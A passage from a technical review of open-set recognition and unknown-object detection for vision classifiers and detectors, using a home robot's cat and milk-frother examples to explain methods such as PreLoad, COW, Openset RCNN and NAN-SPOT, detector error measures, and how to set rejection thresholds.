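Outliers can also train a category of their own, like the "other" category that a designer might add to the label set. The evidence on which approach works better is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found such a category less effective than spreading the probability evenly. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, got the opposite result with 300,000 random images as outliers:

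| FPR95, average over six collections | Ten known categories | A hundred known categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Even spread on outliers | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Added category | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Two of the six collections are noise, so the results on photographs alone may well be worse.

The last row is their own design. A plain added category doesn't escape the ReLU theorem, so a known category can still win with near-certainty very far from the training data. PreLoad prevents this by computing the logit of the added class from the squares of the features *g*ᵢ:

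*z*ₙₑw = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *g*ᵢ² + *b*, with every *w*ᵢ greater than 0.

The scores for the known categories are still ordinary weighted sums of the features. If the features grow without limit, their squares grow faster, so the added class's score eventually exceeds every known category's. Rashid and colleagues prove that no known category's probability can approach 1 as an input is scaled up without limit. For ReLU networks that meet a condition on their linear regions, they also prove that scaling up almost any input eventually gives the added class the highest score.

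The theorem doesn't cover the curled-up cat, whose features are too small. Its features for outline, texture, seam and sofa were 3, 4, 0 and 2, which add up to a logit of 9 for "cushion". The squares of these features add up to 29, so if every *w*ᵢ is 0.2 and *b* is −5, the added class has a logit of 0.2 × 29 − 5, or 0.8. The network still classifies the cat as a cushion, with a confidence of 0.99. If all four features were ten times as large, the logits would be 90 for "cushion" and 575 for the added class, and the network would reject the input. It will reject the real cat only if training on outliers has produced a feature that responds to something like fur.

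In the experiments, PreLoad had an FPR95 of 0 on random inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000, while the even-spread method with the ten-category network accepted all of them. On the ordinary collections, PreLoad and the plain added category performed about equally well, so the squaring adds little there.

A network with an added category may also put known objects there in unusual conditions, because a badly lit mug can look like an outlier. As Rashid and colleagues increasingly corrupted the test pictures, the network with a plain added category came to have less reliable confidence than the even-spread networks. A version of PreLoad that started from an already trained network remained more reliable than the network with the plain category.

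### Unlabelled pictures as a source of unknown objects

A robot could collect more relevant outliers than the web offers just by filming the home it works in. The pictures would contain the frother and the cat, but also cushions and mugs, and nobody would have labelled any of them. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, train on a mixture of this kind. Their aim is to save labelling work by picking out the pictures of known categories that are worth showing to a person, and one part of their system learns to separate known from unknown objects:

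1. It trains on the labelled pictures to give known objects low energy, the score computed from all the logits.
2. For each unlabelled picture it draws a category at random and trains the network not to choose that category confidently. With 51 categories, this instruction is wrong for a known object one time in 51 and never wrong for an unknown one.
3. It takes the unlabelled pictures with the highest energy as likely unknowns. Further training pushes their energy above one limit and the energy of labelled known objects below another.
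4. A person labels some of the pictures that look known, and the training repeats with the larger labelled set.

The third step depends on the network's existing ranking. In the earlier example, the cat had an energy of −9.01 and the half-covered cushion −6.17. The system would select the cushion first, and training would push it further towards "unknown" even though it is a known object. The random categories in the second step are meant to reduce such mistakes.

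Lyu and Beksi report better classification than earlier methods for the same labelling effort. They tested on small photographs and ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional object models, so it is still unknown whether their selection method works on pictures from a cluttered flat.

### Classifying by distance to a centre

Robotics researchers have mostly trained on known objects alone. *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2021) compares three methods trained this way: Nearest Non-Outlier, DeepNNO and B-DOC. Like the Mahalanobis score, all three measure how far an object lies from each category's centre, which is the mean of that category's training features. They can add a category by computing a new centre.

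Suppose a recognizer has two features and two categories. Four training cushions have features (4, 1), (6, 3), (3, 3) and (7, 1), so their centre is (5, 2). The centre for flashlights is (1, 8). The robot sees the cat, with features (6.5, 4). Its distance to the cushion centre is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and its distance to the flashlight centre is √(5.5² + 4²) = 6.8. "Cushion" is the nearest category, and the robot accepts that label if the distance is within the threshold. If the half-covered cushion lies 2.8 from the centre, the threshold has to be about 3 for the robot to accept it, and the robot then accepts the cat as a cushion too.

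The frother, at (1.9, 9.2), is 1.5 from the flashlight centre. The three methods treat the two objects as follows, with *d* for the distance to the nearest centre (features and thresholds invented):

| Method | Score | Accepts if | Cat | Frother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Non-Outlier | 1 − *d*/3 | above 0 | 0.17, cushion | 0.50, flashlight |
| DeepNNO | exp(−*d*/2) | above 0.22 | 0.29, cushion | 0.47, flashlight |
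| B-DOC | *d*² / spread of the features (here 1) | at most 9 for cushions, 1 for flashlights | 6.25, cushion | 2.25, unknown |

Nearest Non-Outlier doesn't change the features learned in an earlier round of training. It computes the centres and chooses one threshold for all categories, using pictures held out from training. The method is therefore similar to the distance scores for finished networks and has the same limits.

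DeepNNO trains the features together with the classifier. Its loss treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so a picture of a cushion should score close to 1 for "cushion" and close to 0 for "flashlight". Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores don't have to add up to 1, so an object can score low in every category. The method adjusts its single threshold during training, based on the scores of the pictures it classifies correctly and incorrectly.

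B-DOC adds two loss terms that form clusters. One pulls each picture towards its own category's centre relative to the other centres. The other pulls it towards pictures of the same category in the current batch, relative to the rest of the batch. B-DOC also learns a separate distance threshold for each category, using randomly altered pictures that it excludes from the rest of training. In the example, all flashlights lie within a distance of 1 from their centre, so their threshold can be strict enough to reject the frother. A single threshold wide enough for cushions would have accepted it.

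DeepNNO and B-DOC use an extra loss term and some stored pictures to keep the features from drifting when the robot learns new categories. Otherwise, learning "milk frother" might make the robot worse at recognizing mugs.

This training includes no cats. If B-DOC packs the cushions so tightly that even the half-covered one lies within 1.5 of the centre, and the cat stays at 2.5, a threshold of 2 separates them. But the training may equally draw the cat inwards with the cushions, because it doesn't require the network to keep them apart.

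### COW's stopping rule and threshold

Cappio Borlino, Bucci and Tommasi (2022), in *Contrastive Learning for Cross-Domain Open World Recognition*, replace the several losses with one. Their method, COW, scales every feature vector to length 1, so all pictures lie on a sphere, and compares them by cosine similarity. It makes an altered copy of each training picture, for example cropped or without colour. For each pair of pictures *i* and *j* from the same category, the loss contains

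−log [exp(cos(*i*, *j*)/*T*) / Σₙ exp(cos(*i*, *n*)/*T*)],

where *n* runs over all other pictures in the batch and *T* is a temperature. Suppose *T* is 0.1 and a batch holds two cushions with a similarity of 0.9 and one shoe. If the first cushion's similarity to the shoe is 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers that similarity to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.007. Pictures of one category thus gather together while the categories move apart.

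COW measures distance as *d* = (1 − cos)/2, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for opposite ones. From the training pictures it computes two averages:

- θ, the distance from each category's centre to the nearest other centre
- φ, the distance from a picture to its own category's centre, which serves as the radius of a cluster

Training continues until

λ = θ/(2φ) > 1 + ε,

where ε is a safety margin and λ no longer has anything to do with outliers. If θ is 0.18 and φ is 0.10, λ is 0.9 and the training goes on. At θ = 0.24 and the same φ, λ is 1.2, and training stops if ε is below 0.2. The threshold then follows from the same two averages:

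τ = [sigmoid(λ − *b*) + 1] · φ · (ln λ + 1).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. With *b* = 1.2, τ is 1.5 × 0.10 × 1.18, or 0.18. A cat whose similarity to the cushion centre is 0.6 has a distance of 0.20, which is above τ, so the network labels it unknown. At a similarity of 0.7 the distance is 0.15, which is below τ, and the network labels the cat a cushion.

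Passing the stopping test doesn't guarantee a gap between the clusters. The radius φ is an average, so many pictures lie further out. Distances of this kind also can't simply be added along the sphere. In the example, the two centres are 59 degrees apart and each cluster has an average radius of 37 degrees, so the clusters overlap even though λ is 1.2. By this arithmetic, they would separate only if λ exceeded 1.8. Cappio Borlino and colleagues claim only that clusters can't be well separated when λ is below 1.

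They describe the threshold as free from manual tuning because it adapts to the training data. The designer still chooses ε and *b*, but the results changed little over a reasonable range of both. This low sensitivity is a practical advantage over methods that need examples of unknown objects for tuning. Like the three older methods, COW still makes many errors on pictures from a robot moving around a room.

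### Whether a better classifier is also a better rejector

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, question the assumption behind all these methods that rejection needs special training. They trained a standard classifier and two versions of a specialized method, ARPL, on several datasets, each time holding some categories back as unknown. Accuracy on the known categories and AUROC for rejecting the unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95.

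Part of this correlation presumably comes from pooling the collections. Handwritten digits are easy to name and to tell apart from other digits, while both tasks are hard with varied photographs, so the two numbers would rise together even if no classifier were better than another. Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem in their second experiment by comparing many network designs on the same 1,000 categories of photographs. They found a correlation of 0.63 for unknown categories far from the known ones and 0.88 for close ones. One transformer network did not follow the trend, but its earlier training had included the supposedly unknown categories.

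"Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" improved a plain classifier by training it for longer, varying the training pictures more and using label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct category slightly below 1. On small photographs with 20 known and 180 unknown categories, these changes raised AUROC, which measures how well a score separates known from unknown objects, from 57.7% to 82.7%. Using the maximum logit (the network's largest raw output) as the score instead of confidence raised it to 83.0%. The same training raised the stronger version of ARPL, a method designed to detect unknown categories that also generates artificial unknown examples, from 78.2% to 82.5%. Averaged over six tests, this version was within 0.03 percentage points of the improved plain classifier.

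Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the link between accuracy and the rejection of unknown objects. A network that generalizes better should also have better calibrated confidence, so low confidence can reveal an unknown object. That last step is weak because calibration on known objects doesn't cover unknown ones. A simpler explanation, based on the familiarity hypothesis, is that better classifiers have more specific features. The training changes may also have improved rejection directly rather than through accuracy.

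The comparison still shows that much of the reported progress in specialized methods came from better ordinary training. It doesn't establish a general rule, and 2026 tests with stronger encoders are evidence against one. A good classifier also still confuses many unknown objects with known ones. On bird species, the improved classifier named 86.2% of the known birds correctly, but its AUROC for separating them from closely similar unknown species was only 79.3%, which means it ranked the unknown bird as more familiar in about a fifth of pairs. Better ordinary training is still a sensible first step for a home robot, because it requires no outlier examples and should also help the robot label known objects more accurately.

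## Object detectors: unknown objects mislabelled, missed or reported as unknown

Unlike a classifier, a detector has to find each object before naming it, and it learns to do so from pictures in which every unlabelled thing counts as background. It may therefore label a milk frother on the counter "flashlight", label it "unknown", or draw no box around it.

### How a detector learns to ignore objects

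Many of the methods below build on Faster R-CNN, a detector that works in two stages, proposing regions and then classifying them:

1. A stack of layers turns the whole frame into a map of features.
2. A region proposal network scores thousands of overlapping candidate boxes by objectness, an estimate of how likely each is to hold an object of any kind. It adjusts their edges and passes on the best 1,000 or so.
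3. A second network takes the features inside each proposed box and computes softmax probabilities for the known categories and for one more, "background".
4. The software drops every box whose best known category scores below a threshold. Where several boxes with the same label overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression.

During training, the software labels candidates as objects or background by comparing them with boxes that people have drawn. It measures the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the drawn box around a flashlight is 20 by 100 pixels, and a candidate covers 90 of its 100 rows and nothing outside it, the IoU is 1,800/2,000, or 0.9. A common rule counts candidates above 0.7 as objects and those below 0.3 as background.

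Suppose a frother lies near the flashlight in a training picture. Nobody has drawn a box around it, because "milk frother" isn't in the label set, so the candidates around it have an IoU of about 0 with every drawn box and count as background. If the network gives one of them an objectness of 0.8, the loss is −log(1 − 0.8), or 1.61. At 0.1 it is only 0.11, so training pushes the network to ignore the frother. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning*, blame this rule for region proposal networks' difficulty with new kinds of objects. Two popular datasets, Pascal VOC with 20 categories and COCO with 80, both leave many objects unlabelled.

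An ordinary classifier lacks examples of unlisted objects, but a detector may see thousands of them during training and learn a wrong answer for each. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, therefore separate unknown objects that appear unlabelled in the training pictures from those that never appear there. They point out that many VOC pictures contain unlabelled objects from the 60 COCO categories that researchers use as "unknown" in tests. In a home, wooden spoons belong to the first kind because they appear in the background of many kitchen photographs, and gadgets that came on the market after the pictures were taken belong to the second.

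### Three outcomes for an unknown object

Suppose the detector's categories include flashlights, mugs and cushions, and it keeps only boxes that score at least 0.5 for one of its categories. If the second stage gives the frother 0.90 for "flashlight" and 0.08 for "background", the detector reports a flashlight, but if the scores are 0.10 and 0.85, it reports nothing. It also reports nothing if the proposal network ranks every candidate box around the frother below the top 1,000, because the second stage never processes those boxes. The detector can label a box "unknown" only if the designer adds a way to do so, such as a rejection score for the boxes it keeps.

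That score can only move objects from the first outcome to the third. Let *B* be the share of unknown objects that get a box, and *r* the share of those that the score rejects. Then

- *B*(1 − *r*) of the unknown objects keep a known label,
- *Br* are reported as unknown, and
- 1 − *B* get no box.

Say a flat holds 20 unknown objects, the detector draws boxes around 8 of them, and the score rejects 6 of those. The robot then reports 30% of the unknown objects as unknown, mislabels 10% and misses 60%. A perfect score, with *r* = 1, would raise the reported share only to 40%. The rejection threshold changes *r* but not *B*.

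In practice *B* can be small. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard test for rejection scores on detectors. A Faster R-CNN trained on road scenes drew no box in 59% of the pictures in one collection of unknown objects. One trained on the everyday photographs of VOC drew none in 27% to 36%. The AUROC and FPR95 that earlier researchers had published for the road-scene detector on that collection were therefore based on about 40% of the pictures. In one example the detector misses camels and wrongly reports a car, and both measures count only the car.

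Lowering the threshold for boxes raises *B*. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (Pershouse, Miller and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a very simple method, which treats every box from an ordinary Faster R-CNN with a confidence below 0.2 as an unknown object. In a test with 20 known categories, this rule found 17.9% of the unknown objects. The five specialized detectors with published figures found between 4.9% and 21.8%, and three of them found less than the simple rule. However, a low-scoring box may instead contain a familiar object in bad light, such as a mug, or only background, such as a patch of wallpaper, and the rule would wrongly report either as an unknown object.

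### Measures for detectors

The absolute open-set error (AOSE) counts the unknown objects that a detector gives a known label. It grows with the size of the test, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by the number of annotated unknown objects. In the flat with 20 unknown objects, the AOSE is 2 and the normalized error is 10%.

Wilderness impact (WI) measures how much the unknown objects reduce the precision of the known labels. Let *TP* be the number of correct known boxes, *FP*ₖ the number of wrong ones that have nothing to do with unknown objects, and *FP*ᵤ the number of unknown objects with a known label. Without unknown objects the precision is *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*ₖ), and with them it is *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*ₖ + *FP*ᵤ). The wilderness impact is the first divided by the second, minus 1:

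WI = (*TP* + *FP*ₖ + *FP*ᵤ)/(*TP* + *FP*ₖ) − 1 = *FP*ᵤ/(*TP* + *FP*ₖ).

Researchers usually set the confidence threshold so that the detector finds 80% of the known objects. With 80 correct boxes, 20 ordinary errors and 10 mislabelled unknown objects, precision falls from 80% to 73% and wilderness impact (WI) is 10/100, or 10%. WI improves as ordinary errors increase. With 60 of them instead of 20, it drops to 10/140, or 7%, although the robot mislabels just as many unknown objects.

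Unknown recall, *Br* above, is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and reports as unknown. It is the only one of the three measures that reflects missing boxes, but a detector can raise it by drawing "unknown" boxes everywhere. If it draws 100 of them and 12 fall on the 20 unknown objects, recall is 60%, but only 12% of the boxes are right. Average precision for unknown objects accounts for both recall and the share of boxes that are right. Ammar and colleagues note that it mixes two different failures, since a detector that finds every unknown object but gives each a known label scores 0, the same as one that finds nothing.

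All these measures require people to agree on what an object is. Ammar and colleagues ask whether a detector should report a person as one object or also report body parts and clothes. The same question arises for a frother and its whisk. Ammar and colleagues favour a hierarchy, in which the designer names broad groups such as "vehicle" and only unlisted members of those groups count as unknown objects. For a home robot, the groups might be animals, kitchen tools and toys. This makes the test fair, but it excludes anything outside the groups, even if the robot bumps into it.

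### Checking the label of a finished box

Dropout sampling, which Dimity Miller and three co-authors proposed for detectors in 2018, checks how stable a label is. The software runs the detector several times on the same frame, with a different random set of features switched off each time, and groups overlapping boxes. It averages the softmax probabilities within each group and computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 when one category has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

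Suppose the curled-up cat gets probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.20 for "cushion" in four runs, with the remaining probability on "shoe" each time. The averages are 0.61 and 0.39, and their entropy is 0.67. A cushion in full view that gets 0.99 every time has an entropy of 0.06, so a threshold of 0.4 separates the two. A frother that strongly activates all the features of a flashlight would probably be labelled "flashlight" in every run and so not be flagged as unknown. The method is also slow, because ten full runs per frame cut a robot's frame rate to a tenth.

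A Gaussian mixture needs only one run. It models the logits that each known category normally produces as a sum of several bell-shaped clusters:

*G*ₖ(*z*) = Σₘ *π*ₘ *N*(*z*; *μ*ₘ, *S*ₘ),

where cluster *m* of category *k* has weight *π*ₘ, centre *μ*ₘ and covariance *S*ₘ. A distance to a single mean can fail for mugs filmed from the side and from above, but a mixture can give each view its own cluster. If the "mug" logits of the two views centre on 8 and 14, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both views are equally common, a logit of 8 has a density of 0.20 and a logit of 11, halfway between, only 0.004.

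Pershouse and colleagues built such mixtures into OW-RCNN, a modified Faster R-CNN. They fit one mixture per category to the logits of its training examples and use the lowest density among those examples as the threshold. They relabel a box as "unknown" if its density falls below the threshold. They apply this check only to boxes with a class score below 0.5, so that errors in the mixtures can't overturn high-scoring labels. As a result, a frother that scores 0.98 for "flashlight" isn't checked.

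The effect was correspondingly small. In the test with 20 known categories, the mixtures cut open-set errors from 7,061 to 6,957 and raised unknown recall from 37.6% to 37.7%. With 40 and 60 known categories, they removed about 15% and 10% of the errors. Nearly all of the recall came from an earlier change to how the detector proposes and scores regions, without which it reported no unknown objects. That change also raised errors from 6,510 to 7,061. The simple 0.2 rule produced only 3,925 errors in the 20-category test, although it found fewer than half as many unknown objects. The simple rule could well be better for a robot that handles fragile or living things.

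### Proposing regions without classifying them

The change that helped OW-RCNN goes back to a 2021 idea for training proposals without a yes-or-no question about whether a region holds an object. The network instead predicts how well a box fits. For a point inside a drawn box, let *l*, *r*, *t* and *b* be its distances to the left, right, top and bottom edges. The point's centerness is

√[(min(*l*, *r*)/max(*l*, *r*)) × (min(*t*, *b*)/max(*t*, *b*))].

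In a box of 20 by 100 pixels, the midpoint has a centerness of 1. A point 5 pixels from the left edge and 20 from the top has a centerness of √(5/15 × 20/80), or 0.29. The network learns to predict centerness only from points inside drawn boxes. An unlabelled frother is therefore left out of this part of the training, so the network no longer learns to give it a low score. What the network learns about outlines and edges from mugs and flashlights can carry over to the frother.

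Zhou and colleagues use these proposals in a detector called Openset RCNN. The detector also predicts each box's IoU with the object, and it calculates an objectness score as the square root of the product of centerness and IoU. For example, a predicted centerness of 0.8 and IoU of 0.5 give √0.4, or about 0.63. The detector discards boxes that score below 0.05.

A second part decides whether each box is known or unknown. It compresses the box's features into 256 numbers and compares them with one learned prototype per known category, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). Training penalizes a box that is more than 0.1 from its own category's prototype or less than 0.9 from the nearest other prototype. For example, a mug at 0.3 from "mug" and 0.6 from "flashlight" has a loss of 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5. At run time, the detector labels a box "unknown" if its nearest prototype is further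 away than a fixed threshold, and a softmax classifier names the rest. Unlike the mixtures in OW-RCNN, this check covers every box, however confident its label would be.

In VOC and COCO, a correct "unknown" box around an unlabelled object counts as an error. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the detector on a reorganized version of GraspNet-1billion, a fully labelled collection of tabletop objects made for research on robot grasping. They treated 28 of its 88 categories as known and up to 60 as unknown. The table shows the results for one of these tabletop tests, with 15,360 pictures, and for everyday photographs from VOC and COCO. PROSER and OpenDet are earlier methods that train an extra output for unknown objects.

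| Detector | AOSE, everyday | WI, everyday | Unknown recall, everyday | AOSE, tabletop | WI, tabletop | Unknown average precision, tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15,058 | 21.4% | 0% | 236,779 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Dropout sampling | 13,031 | 17.3% | 19.7% | 182,647 | 0.35% | 27.3% |
| PROSER | 13,993 | 21.2% | 37.9% | 177,889 | 0.30% | 45.0% |
| OpenDet | 12,080 | 13.7% | 36.5% | 178,976 | 0.34% | 36.6% |
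| Openset RCNN | 10,452 | 11.8% | 53.7% | 53,047 | 0.27% | 49.3% |

On the tabletop pictures, Openset RCNN cut open-set errors by 78%, from about 15 per picture to 3.5, but wilderness impact (WI) barely changed. This is probably because WI counts only boxes above a fairly strict score threshold, and most of the errors removed had low scores. The tabletop result therefore shows much less progress on confident mistakes, such as the frother labelled a flashlight at 0.98, than the drop in open-set errors suggests. On the everyday photographs, however, WI fell by almost half.

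Zhou and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on the tabletop pictures. The new proposals alone reduced the errors only from 254,027 to 236,594, because the detector still could not report "unknown". The prototypes alone corrected most of the wrong labels, reducing the errors to 69,339, with an average precision of 37.3% for unknown objects. Adding the proposals raised that precision to 49.3% by supplying boxes for objects that the detector would otherwise have missed.

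The distance threshold needs to be set carefully. It was 0.23 for the everyday photographs and 0.09 for the tabletop, so a cat at a distance of 0.15 from "cushion" would be labelled a cushion under the first threshold and unknown under the second.

Zhou and colleagues then had a robot arm clear a cluttered table, putting known objects in one bin and unknown objects in another. A fixed depth camera filmed the table, the detector drew boxes around objects, and separate software proposed grasps from the 3D data. The arm carried out the best-scoring grasp inside a detected box. The five tasks had 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 objects, and the arm attempted each task five times with each of three detectors, which makes 175 objects per detector if it reached them all. Openset RCNN had a higher average completion rate than PROSER and OpenDet. The researchers separately counted unknown objects taken for known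 ones, known objects taken for unknown ones, and missed objects. This is good practice because the first two errors put an object in the wrong bin, while the third leaves it on the table. A fixed camera above a table has a much easier view than a camera on a robot driving through a flat.

Because its proposals don't depend on categories, OW-RCNN sometimes drew boxes around parts of objects, such as legs or eyes, and around patches of noisy background. A home robot with this detector might report a cat's leg as one unknown object and the sofa's pattern as another.

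### Near unknowns get the wrong label, far ones get no box

Classifiers have more trouble with unknown objects that resemble known categories ("near") than with those that don't ("far"). Montoya and colleagues found that the pattern is less simple for detectors. They sorted pictures of unknown objects by how much the objects resemble the 20 VOC categories. Near objects include laptops, which resemble televisions, beds, which resemble couches, and foxes and bears, which resemble dogs. A third group, "farther", contains everyday pictures for detectors trained on road scenes. They tested two versions of Faster R-CNN, as well as YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, with rejection scores including energy, ViM and nearest-neighbour distance. They set the threshold for each score to accept 95% of known objects.

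On average, the detectors reported about 14% of the near unknowns as unknown. In the farther group, the share was about 3% with scores computed from the outputs and 9% with those computed from the features. The detectors also gave the near unknowns a wrong known label most often, and the share mislabelled fell steadily towards the farther group. Both results make sense if a detector relies on familiar features to draw a box. A bed has enough in common with a couch to get a box, and the same similarity tends to get it labelled "couch". An object with few familiar features looks like background to the detector, so it gets no box.

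The farther group uses different detectors, trained on road scenes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distance. These detectors had an average precision of 31% to 33% on their own categories, compared with 49% to 70% for the others, so some of the drop may come from weaker detectors. But the trend already appears between the near and far groups, which use the same detectors. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear difference between the groups.

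A detector with the tabletop categories will therefore often draw a box around the frother but give it the wrong label. It may draw no box around the cat, and the robot's software would then treat the sofa as empty. That could be worse than labelling the cat a cap, because a box with the wrong label still marks the place as occupied.

The test pictures are another source of error. Montoya and colleagues found people and dining tables, both known categories, in pictures that should have contained only unknown objects. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that up to 13% of the objects in such test sets belong to known categories. Suppose 13 of the 100 supposedly unknown objects in a test are actually known. If a detector correctly names those 13 and wrongly accepts 20 of the other 87 as known, the test gives a false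 acceptance rate of 33%, when the true rate is 23%. Differences of a few points between published methods are hard to trust on such data.

Wu and colleagues also propose changing the detector instead of adding a score. They generate pictures of objects that resemble the known categories and train the detector to give them low objectness. On road scenes this cut a YOLO model's false detections by 91%. Because the method suppresses boxes, though, an object that would have had a wrong label presumably ends up with no box instead of an "unknown" one. That suits a robot looking for a flashlight to fetch, since it will leave the frother alone, but not a robot that needs to know where things are.

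### Better labels and leftover boxes

In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) manually labelled the unknown objects that the makers of an existing test collection had left out. Their version, COCO-Open, has 1,853 labelled unknown objects in 890 pictures, while the original had 433 in 897. They also removed pictures in which it was unclear what counts as an object, such as a bowl of soup with pieces of vegetables and meat.

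The new labels changed the results even though the detectors were the same. Unknown recall for NAN-SPOT, developed by the team that made the labels, fell from 48.1% to 39.2%, and its open-set errors (AOSE) rose from 104 to 308. Errors for an older detector, CAT, rose from 1,343 to 4,131. CAT's new total is more than twice the number of labelled unknown objects, so AOSE must count several wrong boxes on the same object. A robot would merge or discard many of these boxes, so AOSE is a poor guide to how many unknown objects it would misname.

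NAN-SPOT leaves a finished detector unchanged and adds a small program that estimates objectness. One of its inputs is the negative-aware norm, the sum of the sizes of the features divided by the number of active ones. Features of (0, 3, 0, 5) give 8/2, or 4, and features of (2, 2, 2, 2) give 8/4, or 2, so a few strong responses count for more than many weak ones. The program combines this norm with the confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the edges of the picture. Training the program took about a minute, while training the four detectors that Zhang and colleagues compared it with took at least 140 hours.

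The norm itself contributed little, as unknown recall was 37.4% without it and 39.2% with it. Training also needs a few hundred pictures with labelled unknown objects. More importantly for confident mistakes, NAN-SPOT accepts any box whose confidence exceeds a threshold (0.25 in the tests) as a known object, so only boxes below the threshold can become "unknown". The method finds objects that the detector had set aside, but the frother labelled a flashlight with 0.98 confidence keeps that label.

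*Hyp2Former* (Lu, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) also looks for unknown objects among the regions left over, but it draws exact outlines instead of boxes. It arranges the known categories in a tree, for example object, animal, dog, and training pulls the features of a dog towards all three. If an outline fits no known category well but lies close to one of the broader ones, the system labels it an unknown object. With a suitable tree, the curled-up cat might end up near "animal", which would give the robot more information than "unknown" does.

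On photographs of road hazards, labelling every leftover outline as unknown scored 9.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines recognition with outline accuracy. The tree and a ranking of the candidates raised this to 12.2, while the score on known categories fell from 59.1 to 53.9. The nearest category isn't always sensible. For example, a trash container was closest to "truck" and a box was closest to "pole".

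A detector can also contradict itself about a single object. Several proposals usually cover the frother, and some may get the label "flashlight" while others become "unknown". Non-maximum suppression doesn't settle the matter if it treats known and unknown boxes separately, as it does in Openset RCNN, so the robot can receive both answers. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Proposals*, solve this by making one decision per region:

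1. The software links any two boxes with an IoU of at least 0.6 and treats each linked group as one region.
2. It cuts the region out of the picture and passes it through a separate, general-purpose image network.
3. From the resulting logits it computes an energy score. If the score falls short of a threshold, it removes the known labels in the group, and otherwise it removes the "unknown" ones.

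In clutter, a chain of overlapping boxes could link two neighbouring objects, so that both receive the same label. The tests used images of animals, vehicles, birds and traffic signs. In each test, the unknown objects belonged to the same broad group as the known ones but were not on the detector's list of classes, as with the hierarchy that Ammar and colleagues favour. Tang and colleagues summarize each test by the harmonic mean of the average precision for known objects and for unknown objects, which is high only if both are high. Averaged over the four tests, their method scored 34.1, compared with 27.3 for OpenDet, the best earlier method.

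On the bird pictures, OpenDet's average precision for unknown species was 27.0%. Grouping alone raised it to about 34%, and a second change, which gives more weight in training to boxes that only partly cover an object, raised it to about 35% on its own. Together they raised it to 40.5%, while precision on known species stayed at about 63%. These are near unknowns, so the gain is relevant to objects like the frother. But Tang and colleagues set a separate energy threshold for each division of the categories into known and unknown, and a designer equipping a robot for an unfamiliar home has to choose a threshold without knowing what the unknown objects will be.

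## Setting the rejection threshold and testing it on look-alike objects

A designer can set a rejection threshold using only known objects, because the false rejection rate depends only on them. Measuring how well the threshold rejects unknown objects, such as frothers and cats, requires a separate test. The result means little if the designer has already used the same objects to choose the score or its settings.

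### Reading the threshold off known objects

The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer photographs known objects with the robot's own camera and keeps these pictures out of all earlier work, including training and the computation of means or stored features.
2. The designer decides what share of known objects the robot may wrongly report as unknown, say 5%.
3. The software computes the rejection score of every held-out picture and sorts the results. With 200 pictures and a score such as the negative energy, where high means familiar, the threshold is the eleventh-lowest score. The ten pictures below it are the 5%.
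4. With the threshold fixed, the designer tests it on further known objects and on unknown objects that played no part in any earlier choice.

Training pictures won't do for the third step. The network has fitted itself to them and usually finds them more familiar than new pictures of the same things, so a threshold read off them would reject more than 5% of the mugs in a real kitchen. (Even a threshold from held-out pictures can fail when the lighting or the clutter changes.)

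Two hundred pictures also give only a rough estimate of the false rejection rate. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 1.5 percentage points, so a threshold meant to reject 5% of familiar objects could easily reject 3% or 7%. The estimate is much rougher if the pictures are ten frames each of 20 mugs rather than one each of 200 different mugs. A stricter target needs many more pictures, because a 1% threshold set with 200 would depend on the two least typical ones. In *ICONIC-444*, which presents a collection of pictures from an industrial sorting machine, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) argue that rejecting 5% of good items is typically unacceptable in practice, and they also report results at 1%.

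Published tests have often gone wrong at the fourth step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an enlarged edition of the OpenOOD test collection, point out that earlier researchers chose their settings using the test pictures. For a network with the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they set aside 5,000 known and 1,763 unknown pictures for tuning, and no category of unknown objects appears in both the tuning and the test pictures. They also keep the categories of outliers used in training out of the test. The first edition of OpenOOD did not, so part of its test checked only whether a network could recognize categories it had already seen labelled as outliers. A designer who tunes a threshold with one milk frother and tests it with another makes the same mistake on a small scale.

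### Thresholds for each category

A designer can give any score a separate threshold for each category, as B-DOC does. Suppose the 200 held-out pictures show 100 cushions and 100 flashlights. Under a single threshold, the ten rejected pictures might be nine cushions and one flashlight, because cushions vary more. A frother that the network labels "flashlight" would then pass even if it looked less typical than 97 of the 100 flashlights.

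With a threshold for each category, the software rejects the five lowest-scoring cushions and the five lowest-scoring flashlights. The overall false rejection rate is still 10 in 200, but the software now rejects the frother. It is also more likely to accept the cat as a cushion, because the cushion threshold is lower. A designer who worries about cats can raise that threshold by allowing ten false rejections per 100 cushions, but the robot will then leave a few more cushions on the floor.

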